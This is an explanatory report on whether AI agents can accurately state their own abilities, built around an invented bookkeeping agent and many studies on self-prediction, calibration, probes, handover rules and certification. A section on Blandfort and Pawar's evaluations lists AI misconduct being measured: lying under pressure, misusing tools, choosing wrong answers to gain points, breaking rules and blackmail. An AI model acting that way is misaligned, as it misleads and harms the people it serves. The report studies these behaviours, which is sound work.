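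Better feedback also helped the models' own estimates. In a separate experiment, three models received a correct verdict on each of 398 answers. GPT-5.5 then scored 0.99, DeepSeek-V4-Pro more than 0.99, and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B only 0.84. When the researchers reversed 30% of the verdicts at random, GPT-5.5's score fell to 0.72 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's to 0.76, while Qwen2.5-7B's rose slightly, probably by luck. The two strong models could summarise a record well but had no good way to tell that part of it was false.

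The users were simulated, and real customers may be more or less informative. The owner of the invented firm might thank the bookkeeper for every reconciliation and discover the errors months later. The agent's record of positive messages would then be worse than no record. An accountant's review of even a few files would be more useful.

### Predicting scores on new questions

Most of LADDER measures how well an estimate describes answers the model gave during the study. Yin and colleagues also ran a small test of prediction, which is closer to what a customer needs. Six small Qwen models with tools answered eight questions in each of the 20 subjects. The first four in each subject served as a record of past results, and the researchers tried to predict accuracy on the last four. The table shows the average error in percentage points.

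| Model | One overall average from the first half | Unaided profile | Separate count for each subject from the first half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 19.0 | 44.6 | 30.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.7 | 25.2 | 28.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 23.3 | 24.8 | 25.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 24.2 | 21.6 | 19.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 16.6 | 21.1 | 16.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 20.6 | 21.7 | 17.1 |

The unaided profile predicted better than one overall average in only one of the six cases, Qwen3-4B. Separate counts for each subject predicted better than the overall average in two. For these models, a customer who knew only the average success rate could usually have predicted at least as well without the agent's profile.

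The comparison puts the unaided profile at a disadvantage, because the overall average came from the model's real results, while the profile also had to estimate the model's overall level. Four questions per subject also leave very little room for any method to do well. If a model's true accuracy in a subject is 75%, its score on four questions will differ from 75% by 16 points on average, so even a perfect estimate would have an error about as large as the best result in the table, 16.6 points. A larger test might find useful information in the profiles that this one couldn't detect, particularly with stronger models.

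### Understatement here and overconfidence on coding tasks

Several strong models understated their accuracy in LADDER, whereas every model that Barkan and colleagues tested overestimated its success on coding tasks. Part of the difference arises because a more accurate model has less room to overstate its accuracy. A model that gets 93% of questions right can overstate its accuracy by at most 7 points but can understate it by up to 93. A model that succeeds at 40% of coding tasks can overstate its success rate by up to 60 points.

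The difficulty of the work probably explains more of it. The models that Michael and colleagues tested were overconfident on average but underconfident on easy questions. When their guesses about a person's age at death only had to be within 20 years, they claimed an 81% chance of being right, but the true chance was 92%. Psychologists have long found the same pattern in people, and the simplest explanation is statistical. If stated confidence is a noisy measure of accuracy and changes less than accuracy does, it will be too high on hard work and too low on easy work, even without a tendency to boast or be modest.

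LADDER's results on MMLU-Pro, with 15 questions in each of ten subjects, partly fit this explanation.

| Model | Signed bias on MMLU | Average claim on MMLU-Pro | Actual accuracy on MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | +0.01 | 84% | 60% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | +0.05 | 77% | 51% |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.06 | 76% | 86% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.19 | 78% | 88% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −0.23 | 75% | 76% |

GPT-5.4 claimed about 84% accuracy on both sets of questions, but it scored 83% on MMLU and 60% on MMLU-Pro. Its claim was almost exactly right on MMLU and 24 points too high on MMLU-Pro.

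The direction of the error also varies within coding. *Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025) tested six models on multiple-choice questions about 37 programming languages. The models were most overconfident about rare languages, such as COBOL and Prolog, and well calibrated or underconfident about common ones, such as Python. In LADDER, 13 of the 16 models with usable data were underconfident in their answers to HumanEval, a set of short and fairly easy programming problems, while 14 of the 16 were overconfident on a test of calling software tools correctly. These two results concern confidence in single answers, so they are only indirect evidence about claims covering whole categories of work.

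Difficulty can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the same accuracy on MMLU, yet one understated it by 6 points and the other by 68. Other explanations are conjecture. Some developers may train their models to sound modest, or the models may have been cautious because they were asked for an estimate without any history. A model may also be more confident when it can see a particular task, as in the coding experiments, than when it has only a subject's name. An experiment could test this last explanation by asking the same models about the same coding tasks twice, once by category and once task by task.

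## Whether the answer is about this agent or about AI in general

An agent can describe its abilities correctly without knowing anything about itself in particular. Suppose the invented bookkeeper correctly says that it gets most bank statements right but has trouble with split payments. The model may only have learned from its training text that bookkeeping software has trouble with split payments. Another agent that handles split payments perfectly might give the same answer for the same reason.

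An answer based on general knowledge of AI is still useful if the agent is typical. But it doesn't help the owner choose between two agents, because both will give much the same answer, and it leaves out faults that only one of them has, such as a bad PDF reader.

### Where the answer can come from

A language model learns much of what it knows about AI from text that people wrote before the model existed, so the text describes earlier systems. If people wrote that those systems were bad at arithmetic, a newer model may understate its own ability. This is one possible reason Claude Opus 4.5 gave itself less than a 1% chance of solving multiplication problems that it could solve. If the text about AI is mostly advertising, the model may overstate its ability.

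In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked six small and medium-sized models to predict their own accuracy in different exam subjects. On average, each model's predictions had a correlation of +0.38 with the other models' predictions, but only +0.12 with its own results. This is consistent with the predictions having a shared source, which could be common training text or similar training methods. As of early December 2026, no known study separates these two explanations.

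The developer's instructions are another source. "You are an expert bookkeeper" could raise the invented agent's claims without improving its work, and "Refer anything difficult to an accountant" could lower them. The nearest evidence is about character rather than skill. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, gave eleven models descriptions of 30 characters to play. The descriptions made the models' answers about themselves more consistent between conversations in 75% of cases. But when a model's behaviour had not matched its answers before, the descriptions did not make it match.

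Instructions can also contain facts about the agent, such as a list of its tools. An answer based on that list is about this agent, but anyone else who read the list could give the same answer.

A third source is preference training, in which developers adjust a model towards replies that people rate highly. People may prefer a confident assistant or a modest one, so this could push claims in either direction. Blandfort and Pawar's results suggest that it encourages models to describe themselves favourably. When models answered about themselves instead of about AI in general, they predicted 15 percentage points less harmful behaviour on average, and 7 points more accuracy in exams. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite predicted that it would behave in a certain way 75% of the time when the description was vague, but 0% once the description made clear that this meant choosing a wrong answer to gain points.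 However, the researchers did not compare models before and after preference training, so its role is still a guess.

### Nine evaluations with controls

The main purpose of Blandfort and Pawar's study was to find out whether a model's answers about itself contain anything specific to that model. They used nine evaluations, each divided into many conditions. In the capability evaluation, a condition is an exam subject, and its measured rate is the share of 20 questions the model gets right. The other eight evaluations concern conduct:

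- making biased decisions about people
- giving up a right answer when a user objects
- choosing a wrong answer for points
- misusing tools under pressure
- lying under pressure
- breaking an airline's rules for a customer
- passing customers to a human
- harmful acts such as blackmail

Six of the twelve model entries were small and medium-sized models. The other six were Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each with reasoning on and off. Fifteen methods predicted the rate for every condition, and each method's score was the correlation between its predicted rates and the measured rates. A method scored high if it predicted higher rates where the measured rates were higher, even if all its predictions were too high. A method that predicted the same rate for every condition scored zero.

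A positive score for self-report could come from general knowledge about AI agents, so the researchers added three controls. The first is the same question asked about "capable AI agents in general". If the answers predict a model's behaviour as well as its answers about "you" do, asking about "you" has added nothing. The second control predicts the model's behaviour from other models' answers about themselves. The third uses the other models' average measured behaviour instead of their answers.

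| Prediction method | Average score | Capability evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Self-report from a description | +0.04 | +0.06 |
| Generic question from a description | +0.16 | +0.10 |
| Model chooses which of two situations is likelier for it | +0.22 | +0.29 |
| Self-report after seeing its own past results | +0.19 | +0.10 |
| Another model's prediction from the same past results | +0.28 | +0.19 |
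| Self-report after seeing the exact test items | +0.24 | +0.43 |
| Generic question with the exact items | +0.28 | +0.40 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, with the exact items | +0.35 | +0.62 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | +0.53 | +0.83 |

The averages cover all nine evaluations, except that the two rows with past results and the row for choosing between two situations cover eight.

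More information improved the predictions, but asking about the model itself did not. With the exact items, predictions scored 0.03 higher for the generic question than for the question about "you", a difference that could be chance. Past results were at least as useful to an outsider as to the model itself. The researchers told Claude Sonnet 4 which model it was judging, and it made better predictions from that model's record than the model did.

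The researchers also compared each model's answers with every model's behaviour. Answers based on the exact items correlated at +0.27 with the answering model's own behaviour and +0.25 with other models' behaviour. Stronger models did not give detectably better self-reports, although the study was too small to rule out a modest improvement.

"Would you?" and "would a typical agent?" invite different kinds of answer, which could explain the result. When the question was about "you", 72% of the answers were exactly zero, compared with 49% for the generic question. An answer of exactly zero reads like a statement of policy. To check whether the wording explained the result, the researchers rewrote the descriptions so that "you" appeared only in the final question. The self-report then scored +0.07 and the generic question +0.06. The wording changed the answers, but neither version was more informative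 about the particular model.

The score for choosing between two situations is a point in favour of comparative questions, but in Kim and Moon's tests with images, answers to such questions were less accurate than guessing. Their reliability may depend on the kind of work, so a firm that uses a comparative question should check the answers against results.

### What the capability evaluation can show

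The capability evaluation is the closest of the nine to a general ability claim. Models predicted their accuracy in each of 23 exam subjects from a description alone, and the predictions had almost no correlation with their results (+0.06). The other models' results in the same subjects had a correlation of +0.83, so they were a much better guide to a model's weak subjects than its own predictions.

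This doesn't mean that the models lacked self-knowledge, because there was hardly anything model-specific to know. Blandfort and Pawar estimate how much of the variation belongs to one model with this formula:

model-specific share = 1 − (r / c)²

Here r is the correlation between the model's results and the other models' average. The ceiling, c, is the highest correlation a perfect predictor could reach, given the chance variation in results from only 20 questions per subject. On the capability evaluation the share is about 4%, so r must be about 98% of c, which means that mostly the same subjects were hard for all the models.

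With the exact questions, self-report scored +0.43 and the generic question scored +0.40. This near-tie is weak evidence that models lack knowledge of their own peculiarities, because even a model with perfect knowledge of them would have had little opportunity to use it. The same tie would be much stronger evidence on the airline-rules evaluation, where about 97% of the variation was specific to the model. There, plain self-report scored +0.01, and self-report with the exact items scored +0.11. But the models saw only the beginnings of those long conversations, so some of the failure may come from the difficulty of predicting a conversation.

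The +0.06 is still a bad result for anyone who relies on self-reports. A model could have scored well just by knowing which subjects AI models find hard, but the answers didn't convey even that much.

The capability evaluation also helps explain why models understated their accuracy in LADDER but overstated it on coding tasks. The models understated their accuracy by 8 points on average when they had only a description of each subject, and overstated it by 7 when they saw the questions. Their answers about AI in general moved the same way, from 15 points too low to 5 points too high. So models seem to become more confident in both themselves and other AI systems when they can see the particular task.

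The model-specific share could be much larger for work such as bookkeeping than for exam subjects, because an agent's tools and instructions can give it faults that other agents don't have, but nobody has measured it.

### Training a model on its own record

If models don't know their own tendencies, developers could try to teach them. Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four models (trained the finished models further), each on records of its own answers. Each training example showed a few questions of one kind and asked how many of 100 such questions the model would answer with "yes". The correct reply was the number measured for that model.

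The models learned to predict, for new categories of question, how much more readily they agreed with something when agreeing meant saying "yes" than when it meant saying "no". The correlation between DeepSeek-V4-Flash's predictions and its behaviour rose from −0.17 before training to +0.72 after.

But the training also changed the behaviour that the models had learned to predict. Llama 3.3 70B changed most, so some of what it had learned described its earlier behaviour. The models also did not get better at judging their own abilities. On the capability evaluation, the score for plain self-report fell from +0.23 to +0.20 for Gemma-4-31B and from −0.13 to −0.28 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

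The developer of the invented bookkeeper could train it to say that it gets 70% of bank statements right. The training might change the success rate, so the developer would have to measure it again. The developer also could not assume that the agent's claims about payroll had become more accurate.

### Evidence that models know something about themselves

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) present the best-known evidence on the other side in *Looking Inward*. They count a true statement as introspective only if a stronger model with the same training data could not have produced it. "I am bad at 3-digit multiplication" would not qualify if the model had received a lot of negative feedback on its multiplication, because another model could draw the same conclusion from that feedback.

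To test this, researchers trained one model on facts about its own behaviour and a second model on the same facts about the first. Both models then had to predict features of the first model's replies to new prompts, such as the second letter of the reply or whether the reply would be an even number. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

| Whose replies | Correct predictions by the same model | Correct predictions by the other model |
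|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

The advantage holds in both directions, so one model being stronger can't explain it. More training data didn't remove it, since GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at about 35%. In another experiment, the researchers changed GPT-4o's behaviour with further training, without telling it about the change. Its predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time.

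Binder and colleagues suggest that a model may work out its reply internally and then identify the feature it was asked about. This would explain why the method failed for long replies, such as a film review. The method also gave no advantage in predicting whether a model would abandon an answer under pressure. Llama predicted its own behavior correctly 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 76.5% of the time. Reconciling a bank statement takes many steps, so it is more like the long replies. The models also did little or no better than always guessing the most common reply before they had special training, which a customer's agent usually won't have had.

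Other researchers look inside the model instead of asking it. As a model reads a question, it produces numbers called activations. A probe is a simple statistical formula, used here to predict from the activations whether the answer will be right. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.88 for a probe that predicted, before the model had written any code, which of 444 programming tasks the model would get right. A prediction based on the length of the task scored 0.66.

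Probes can also predict a model's success better than its own stated confidence does. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, trained probes on trivia questions and found that they carried over to questions about cities, famous people and Olympic medals, but not to mathematical word problems. A model may therefore contain information about its chances of success that its answer doesn't reflect, and that information may differ from one kind of work to another.

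In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) found that this information isn't only about which problems people find hard, because their probes predicted a model's failures better than the problems' difficulty for students did. The probes' predictions got worse when the model reasoned for longer. Between the lowest and highest reasoning settings, GPT-OSS-20B's score on maths problems rose from 87% to 92%, but the probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. A more complex probe recovered most of the loss. Agents usually reason at length, so predictions made before they start may be less reliable.

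A successful probe doesn't prove self-knowledge, since it may only detect that a question is hard for every model. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) tested this by predicting one model's success from another model's activations. Across all questions, the other model's activations usually worked about as well as the model's own. But the models were right or wrong together on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of maths questions, which could hide any advantage from using a model's own activations. On questions where the models differed, a model's own activations predicted its success about 5% better for facts and no better for maths. The researchers suspect that the advantage comes from whether the model can retrieve a particular fact from memory.

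### Answers that match behaviour

Kocielnik and colleagues studied when a model's answers about itself match its behaviour. They gave models either a general personality questionnaire or specific questions, such as whether they intended to turn over cards carefully in a particular card game, and then had them do the task. They did not ask whether an outsider could have predicted the models' behaviour equally well.

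Within one conversation, answers to the specific questions correlated at +0.40 with behaviour on three of the four tasks, about as strongly as in people. The correlation was negative on the fourth task, which measured implicit bias. The personality questionnaire predicted nothing. This supports asking the invented bookkeeper about month-end files instead of using a general questionnaire about coping with difficulties.

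In separate conversations, the match often disappeared. The correlation fell from +0.47 to −0.07 for yielding to social pressure, but only from +0.67 to +0.53 for a task about revising confidence. Across all the tasks, only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clear positive relation. Much of the match within a conversation therefore seems to arise because the model's earlier answers, or the framing of the questions, influence what it does next. If the owner asks the bookkeeper how careful it is and then gives it a file in the same conversation, it may work more carefully than usual, which is another reason to use separate sessions.

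Zeng and colleagues tried to train models to predict their own behaviour more accurately. Their nine types of question include "How likely are you to answer this correctly?" and questions about how changing a prompt would affect the answer. These questions can be hard even for strong models. In one example, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved a maths problem, then nearly always got it wrong after the researchers added a misleading statement. Both had predicted that the statement would not change their answer.

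The researchers rewarded three open models for accurate predictions about themselves, using questions from roughly 100 datasets. All three improved on data they had not trained on, and training on one type of question often helped with others. But it was unclear whether the models had gained access to private information. In one test, Qwen predicted Llama's behaviour better than Llama did. A different pair of models did show an advantage for self-prediction.

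### Which findings conflict

Several of these studies asked whether a model can predict itself better than an outsider can, but they tested different kinds of prediction.

| Study | What the predictions were about | Advantage for the model itself |
|---|---|---|
| Binder and colleagues | Features of one short reply, after training | Yes |
| Ashuach and colleagues | Whether one answer is right, from activations | Small for facts, none for maths |
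| Xiao and colleagues | Whether one answer is right, after training | No |
| Zeng and colleagues | How prompt changes affect answers, after training | Not consistent |
| Blandfort and Pawar | Rates over many situations, mostly without training | None detected |

*Generalized Correctness Models* (Xiao, Patil and colleagues, 2025) presents the negative view most fully. After training, Llama 3 70B predicted from the question alone whether it would answer correctly, and was right 77.6% of the time. Qwen2.5-72B, trained to make the same predictions about Llama, was right 78.2% of the time. Records of past results helped much more. A small model trained on the results of eight models predicted Llama 3 70B's success better than Llama's own confidence did.

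Ashuach and colleagues did find a private advantage, but they found almost none until they looked only at questions where the models differed. Xiao and colleagues used all the questions, so they could have missed a small advantage. For a customer, the two results mean much the same, because the advantage is small if it exists.

Binder's result and Blandfort and Pawar's can both be true. Blandfort and Pawar repeated Binder's kind of training on Llama 3.3 70B, and the model's accuracy in predicting features of single replies rose from 46% to 74%. Its average score for plain self-reports across situations rose only from +0.18 to +0.19. They suggest that a model computes a single reply as it reads the prompt, so training can give it access to that reply, but it never computes its success rate over a category in the same way. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

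Binder and colleagues found a large advantage for self-prediction after training, but Zeng and colleagues found one only for some models. The two studies used different questions, models and training methods, so it isn't clear which difference explains the conflicting results. Neither result is direct evidence about claims about general ability, because both studies asked about particular prompts that the model could see.

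### A check to add to the test

The owner of the invented firm can add a check that needs no access to the model's activations. The first part is the control question from the asking procedure, which changes only the subject. "What percentage of these files would you get entirely right?" becomes "What percentage of these files would a typical AI bookkeeping agent get entirely right?" The wording of the conditions should stay the same, because Blandfort and Pawar found that other wording changes also affected the answers.

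The second part is to test similar agents on the same files. If the agent knows something about itself, it should rate itself above the typical agent where it does better than similar agents, and below the typical agent where it does worse. The table applies this to the bookkeeper's earlier claims and results, all with invented figures.

| Category | Claim about itself | Answer about typical agents | Difference | Its result | Similar agents' average | Difference |
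|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank statements | 90% | 88% | +2 | 70% | 85% | −15 |
| Payroll | 80% | 82% | −2 | 95% | 90% | +5 |
| Expense claims | 85% | 85% | 0 | 90% | 88% | +2 |

The bookkeeper rates itself slightly above typical agents on bank statements, where it is much worse, and slightly below them on payroll, where it is better, so its claims don't help predict how it differs from them. The owner could have predicted its results from those of similar agents with an average error of 7 points, compared with 13 from its own claims. Three categories are too few to establish a pattern, but Blandfort and Pawar made the same comparison over many conditions and found no relation between how an agent rated itself relative to typical agents and how it performed relative to them.

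The similar agents should do the same kind of work with similar tools, and if possible one of them should run on the same model. Their results are only a starting estimate, because they can't reveal a fault unique to the bookkeeper. On the airline-rules evaluation, where models differed most, other models' behaviour did not help predict a model's own (−0.09).

Similar agents' claims about themselves are a poor substitute for test results from those agents. On the capability evaluation, other models' plain self-reports had a correlation of −0.10 with a model's results.

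## What to do once the claim has been tested

The bookkeeping agent in the invented example claimed a 90% success rate but got 14 of 20 files right, and a second test found that split payments caused most of the failures. The owner and the developer could withdraw the claim, publish the measured rate, narrow the claim, send some files elsewhere, or change the agent and test it again. The choice depends mostly on money and on whether anyone can recognise a difficult file before the agent starts on it.

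As before, an accountant charges $30 per file, the agent costs $5, and each file it gets wrong costs $200 to correct. Suppose the accountant's records show that 18 of the firm's 60 files (30%) contain split payments. The table uses the success rates from the matched files, 10% with split payments and 93% without.

| Response (invented figures) | Who does the work | Average cost per file |
|---|---|---|
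| Ignore the test | The agent does every file | $69 |
| Withdraw the claim | The accountant does every file | $30 |
| Narrow the claim and send the other files elsewhere | The agent does files without split payments, and the accountant does the rest | $22 |

Withdrawing the claim makes sense when nobody can find a pattern in the failures. Here it would waste an agent that seems to be good at 70% of the files.

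Publishing the measured rate lets each customer decide whether to use the agent. An agent that gets 70% of files right is cheaper than the accountant for any firm that can correct a mistake for less than about $83. But the test had only 20 files, so the 95% interval for the rate runs from 46% to 88%, and the break-even cost per mistake could be anywhere from $46 to $210.

Narrowing the claim works only if someone can identify the excluded files in advance. This is awkward for split payments, because finding them takes some of the matching that the agent was supposed to do. A short program could look for bank lines that equal the sum of several unpaid invoices from one customer, and send the files containing them to the accountant. If it missed one split-payment file in ten, about 4% of the agent's files would still contain split payments, and its success rate would fall to just under 90%.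 The firm therefore has to test the sorting program too.

### Why the narrower claim needs new files

The invented agent's new claim is "I can reconcile at least 90% of month-end files of up to 200 lines that contain no split payments", with the other conditions unchanged. The original sample seems to confirm it, because the agent correctly reconciled 13 of the 14 files without split payments.

However, the owner chose the exclusion by studying the failures in that sample, so excluding those files was bound to raise the score. Suppose the agent had failed on six files by chance, and the owner had checked 20 irrelevant features, each present in six of the 20 files. About half the time, at least one feature would have been present in four or more of the failed files. Excluding the files with that feature would have raised the score from 70% to at least 86%, but the agent's score on new files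 would still have been 70%.

The twelve matched files without split payments are better evidence, because the owner picked them after noticing the pattern. But they weren't a random sample, since the owner needed files in which a customer had paid several invoices separately, so that the program had something to combine. Nobody had set a pass mark for them either.

That leaves 28 unused files, 16 of them without split payments. Suppose the agent attempts each of the 16 once and gets 15 right, or 94%. The exact 95% confidence interval runs from 70% to 99.8%, so the result is consistent with the narrower claim but gives it little support. Supporting it properly would take 29 new files without a failure. The firm produces one file a month, and three in ten contain split payments, so collecting 29 would take more than three years. By then the developer will probably have replaced the agent several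 times. A small firm will therefore rarely have enough files of its own to confirm a good claim, though it can use them to disprove a bad one.

### Who should decide which tasks go elsewhere

The firm could tell the agent its measured rates and let it decide which work to hand over. Wang (2026) tested this in *MIRROR*, a benchmark of models' self-knowledge. The study covered 16 models from eight developers and about 250,000 responses, each from one model to one question in one format and condition.

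The models first answered questions in eight domains, such as arithmetic, spatial reasoning and social situations. Wang measured their confidence in five ways, including how much they bet on an answer and whether they chose to skip the question. Wang concluded that models have partial knowledge of which domains they are good at, but the evidence is fairly weak. If models knew which questions they would get wrong, the five measures should agree, but for the eight models with enough data, the average correlation between the measures ranged from −0.06 to 0.36.

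The models were much worse at predicting their performance on tasks that combine two domains. Wang tested them on 112 tasks covering all 28 pairs of domains. Every model had an average confidence above 73% but got fewer than 54% of the tasks right. Their calibration error was 43 to 76 percentage points larger than on single-domain tasks. Closing the month's books requires working with both bank statements and payroll, so even if the invented bookkeeper has been tested on each, it needs a separate test before it claims it can close the books.

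The experiment on handing over work used 597 tasks, each with two parts from different domains. Wang called a domain weak for a model if the model's accuracy on the earlier questions in that domain was below that model's median. The confident failure rate is the share of weak-domain parts that the model answered on its own and got wrong.

| What the model had | Confident failure rate |
|---|---|
| No information about its scores | 0.600 |
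| Its own scores | 0.605 |
| Its own scores and an instruction to act on them | 0.514 |
| An outside program that made the decision | 0.143 |

Showing the models their own scores made no significant difference. In the LADDER experiments, models could repeat such figures perfectly, so the difficulty seems to be acting on them. The outside program looked up the domain of each part and sent the part to a tool or a person if the model was weak in that domain. Otherwise, the model went ahead. The list of weak domains came from separate questions, so Wang avoided confirming a rule on the same data that suggested it.

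The fall to 0.143 overstates what the program achieved, because a part it handed over could not count as a confident failure, even if the recipient got it wrong. A fairer measure is accuracy on the parts that models still answered alone, which rose from 36% to 46%. The share they handled alone fell from 90% to 46%, and 39% of the handovers were unnecessary. For the headline figures on overall success, Wang assumes that every part handed over is answered correctly. In a side test, the people and tools receiving such parts were right only about half the time. At that accuracy, overall success rose from 37% to 47%, still a useful gain.

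A firm that copies the rule should replace the median threshold. A median splits any set of domains in half, so even an excellent model would have to hand over about half its work. A better threshold for the invented firm is the 87.5% success rate at which the agent costs the same as the accountant.

Most of the models in Wang's study are old, and newer ones may act on their own scores more sensibly. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) compared how often models recognise that they need a tool with how often they call it. Without reasoning, one Qwen model recognised the need 43 percentage points more often than it called the tool, and with reasoning the gap was 2 points.

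Other evidence favours an outside rule. In *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026), seven open models could either answer questions themselves or give up points to consult an expert. When the deduction was largest, a correct answer from the expert scored less than the model's own wrong answer. Even then, each model consulted the expert on between 21% and 94% of trials. In a wider test of 46 models, 16 did so more than half the time.

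On a separate set of trivia questions, You and colleagues then used a simple rule to choose between each model's answer and the expert's by comparing expected scores. The rule's choices scored 0.18 to 0.27 more points per question than the models' own. In this setting, the rule worked just as well when it ignored the model's confidence in each question and used only its measured accuracy on earlier ones.

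### Retraining, and training an agent to forecast failure

The developer could also try to fix the invented bookkeeper, perhaps by training it on split payments. The result would be a different agent, so the old success rates would no longer apply. Retraining can also improve one behavior and damage another, so a developer who retests only the original fault could miss a new one. You et al. trained three models to make better choices about when to ask an expert for help, which cut the points the models lost through bad choices by 59% to 87%. But the models also became less consistent, more often making different choices in situations where the expert's help was worth exactly the same.

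Another possibility is to train the agent to say which files it will get wrong. In the contract experiment by Barkan and colleagues, some models learned from their results within one conversation. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, from October 2026, instead trained the model itself on outcomes. The agent ran on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, and worked in three simulated environments: household tasks in ALFWorld, text games in TextWorld and online shopping in WebShop. At every step it stated its chance, c, of eventually succeeding. When the attempt ended, each step received a reward of:

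1 − (c − Y)²

Here Y is 1 for success and 0 for failure. This reward favours honest forecasts. If the true chance is 30%, an agent that forecasts 30% gets an average reward of 0.79, and one that forecasts 90% gets 0.43.

The table shows AUROC on recorded attempts and how well a formula could predict success from just the step number and the length of the agent's output.

| Environment | Before training | After training | Step number and length only | After training, with their effect removed |
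|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 0.517 | 0.681 | 0.787 | 0.626 |
| TextWorld | 0.578 | 0.722 | 0.855 | 0.677 |
| WebShop | 0.462 | 0.850 | 0.799 | 0.811 |

Failed attempts tend to run longer, so an agent at step 40 is probably failing. In ALFWorld and TextWorld, the simple formula predicted success better than the trained agent did. But the last column is still well above 0.5, so the agent had learned more than how far the attempt had run.

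A live test in ALFWorld gives cleaner evidence, because the step number doesn't help predict success over the first three steps. Four versions of the training raised AUROC over those steps from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. The agent succeeded about as often as before, in roughly one attempt in five. Its calibration error fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, mostly because it had learned to state low confidence in an environment where it usually failed.

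The trained agent got better at recognising, from its first step, which tasks it would fail. It did not get detectably better at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task, although a test in TextWorld found some early improvement. If these results carried over to bookkeeping, the invented agent could learn to flag June as a file for the accountant, but not to notice when a particular attempt at June was going wrong. Deciding where to send files depends on the first skill. The developer would have to provide the training, because it needs many attempts with known results.

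### The market for lemons

Testing costs money, and a developer will pay for it only if customers reward reliable agents. Mittal (2026), in *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons*, argues that current protocols stop customers from doing so. The title refers to a 1970 paper by the economist George Akerlof on markets where buyers can't tell good products from bad ones, or "lemons". Buyers offer only what an average product is worth. Sellers of good products find that price too low and leave, so the average quality drops and the price falls again.

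Suppose half of all bookkeeping agents succeed 92% of the time and the other half 55%, and every A2A agent card reads "Reconciles bank statements with the ledger". A customer who sees only the cards can expect a 73.5% success rate from any of them and will pay accordingly. The developers of the 92% agents spent money on better tools and tests but earn no more than the other developers, so they stop spending it.

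Mittal proposes making false claims unprofitable. If a developer gains g by passing off a weak agent as a strong one, and keeping up the pretence costs c more than an honest claim would, lying is unprofitable when c is greater than g. Only strict tests can create that cost. A 70% agent passes the 29-file test with no failures about once in 31,000 tries, but its developer could get it through the 20-file test by repeating the test a few times.

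Mittal's paper is theoretical. It proves results about a simplified market and illustrates them with a simulation that uses only assumed success rates and no language model. Real customers also have free trials, refunds and other customers' opinions. By Mittal's own reasoning, good developers leave only if the average price is too low to keep them. It is also unclear how much of an open market exists yet. Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026), in *We Have All the Cards*, checked 36.1 million internet domains and found 310 public agent cards.

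In experiments reported in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026), language models bought and sold services whose quality the buyer could not judge. Markets for one-off sales broke down unless sellers were liable for bad work. Repeated dealing brought buyers back, but most of them ended up with a single seller. Reputation may therefore keep a market working but still make it hard for a good new agent to find customers.

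### A record of measured ability

Mittal proposes replacing the bare claim with a record. In the paper's example, an agent that summarises contract clauses publishes a success rate of about 0.91, the name, size and date of the test, the document length above which accuracy falls, the agent's version, and an expiry date 30 days away. The table shows a similar record for the invented bookkeeper, with extra fields for known failures and who did the testing.

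| Field | Invented bookkeeper's entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Reconciles month-end files that contain no split payments |
| Rate | 94%, with a 95% interval of 70% to 99.8% |
| Test | One attempt per file, checked against an accountant's earlier work |
| Sample size | 16 files from one firm, none used before |
| Conditions | Up to 200 lines, 30 minutes, no help, and a program that first removes files with split payments |
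| Known failures | Split payments: 6 of 60 runs correct |
| Version | 1.0.0, with its PDF reader and ledger tool |
| Tested by | The firm's owner and accountant |
| Expiry | 30 June 2027, or any earlier change to the agent |

The record includes a field for the tester because Zhao (2026) argues in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that nobody can check a claim about an agent unless the claim names the records that would settle it and who writes them. Zhao also warns that an evaluation can't establish how an agent will do in a new deployment. Another firm could therefore use this record to decide whether the bookkeeper is worth testing, but not to predict the results that firm would get.

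Measured rates are particularly useful when agents pass work to one another. Suppose one invented agent extracts the lines of a bank statement, another matches them with the ledger, and a third writes the report. If each is right 85% of the time and their failures are independent, the chance that all three are right is:

0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 61%

A chain of agents can fail often even when each agent reports its own success rate accurately. If three agents work in sequence, each is right on 85% of files, and their failures are independent, the chain fails on about four files in ten. If the failures aren't independent, the chain's success rate could be anywhere from 55%, when no two agents fail on the same file, to 85%, when they always fail together. Checks between the steps that catch and correct half of each agent's errors would raise each step's success rate to 92.5% and the chain's to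 79%, again assuming independence.

### The cost of testing and the trouble with certifiers

Mittal estimates that screening requires at most one extra task for each new agent and kind of work. That estimate is far too low, because one correct result is weak evidence of an agent's success rate. A firm with no reconciled files of its own would have to pay $30 for the accountant and $5 for the agent on each of 29 files, about $1,015 in all. At the invented prices, using the agent for the easy files saves the firm less than $8 a month, so the test would take about eleven years to pay for itself.

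A certifier could run one test for a thousand such firms at about a dollar per firm. Agents can already be certified. For example, the AIUC-1 certificate covers security, safety and reliability, and the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a not-for-profit organisation, lets companies display it in its public registry. But a customer who relies on a certificate has to trust the certifier, which may be working for the developer.

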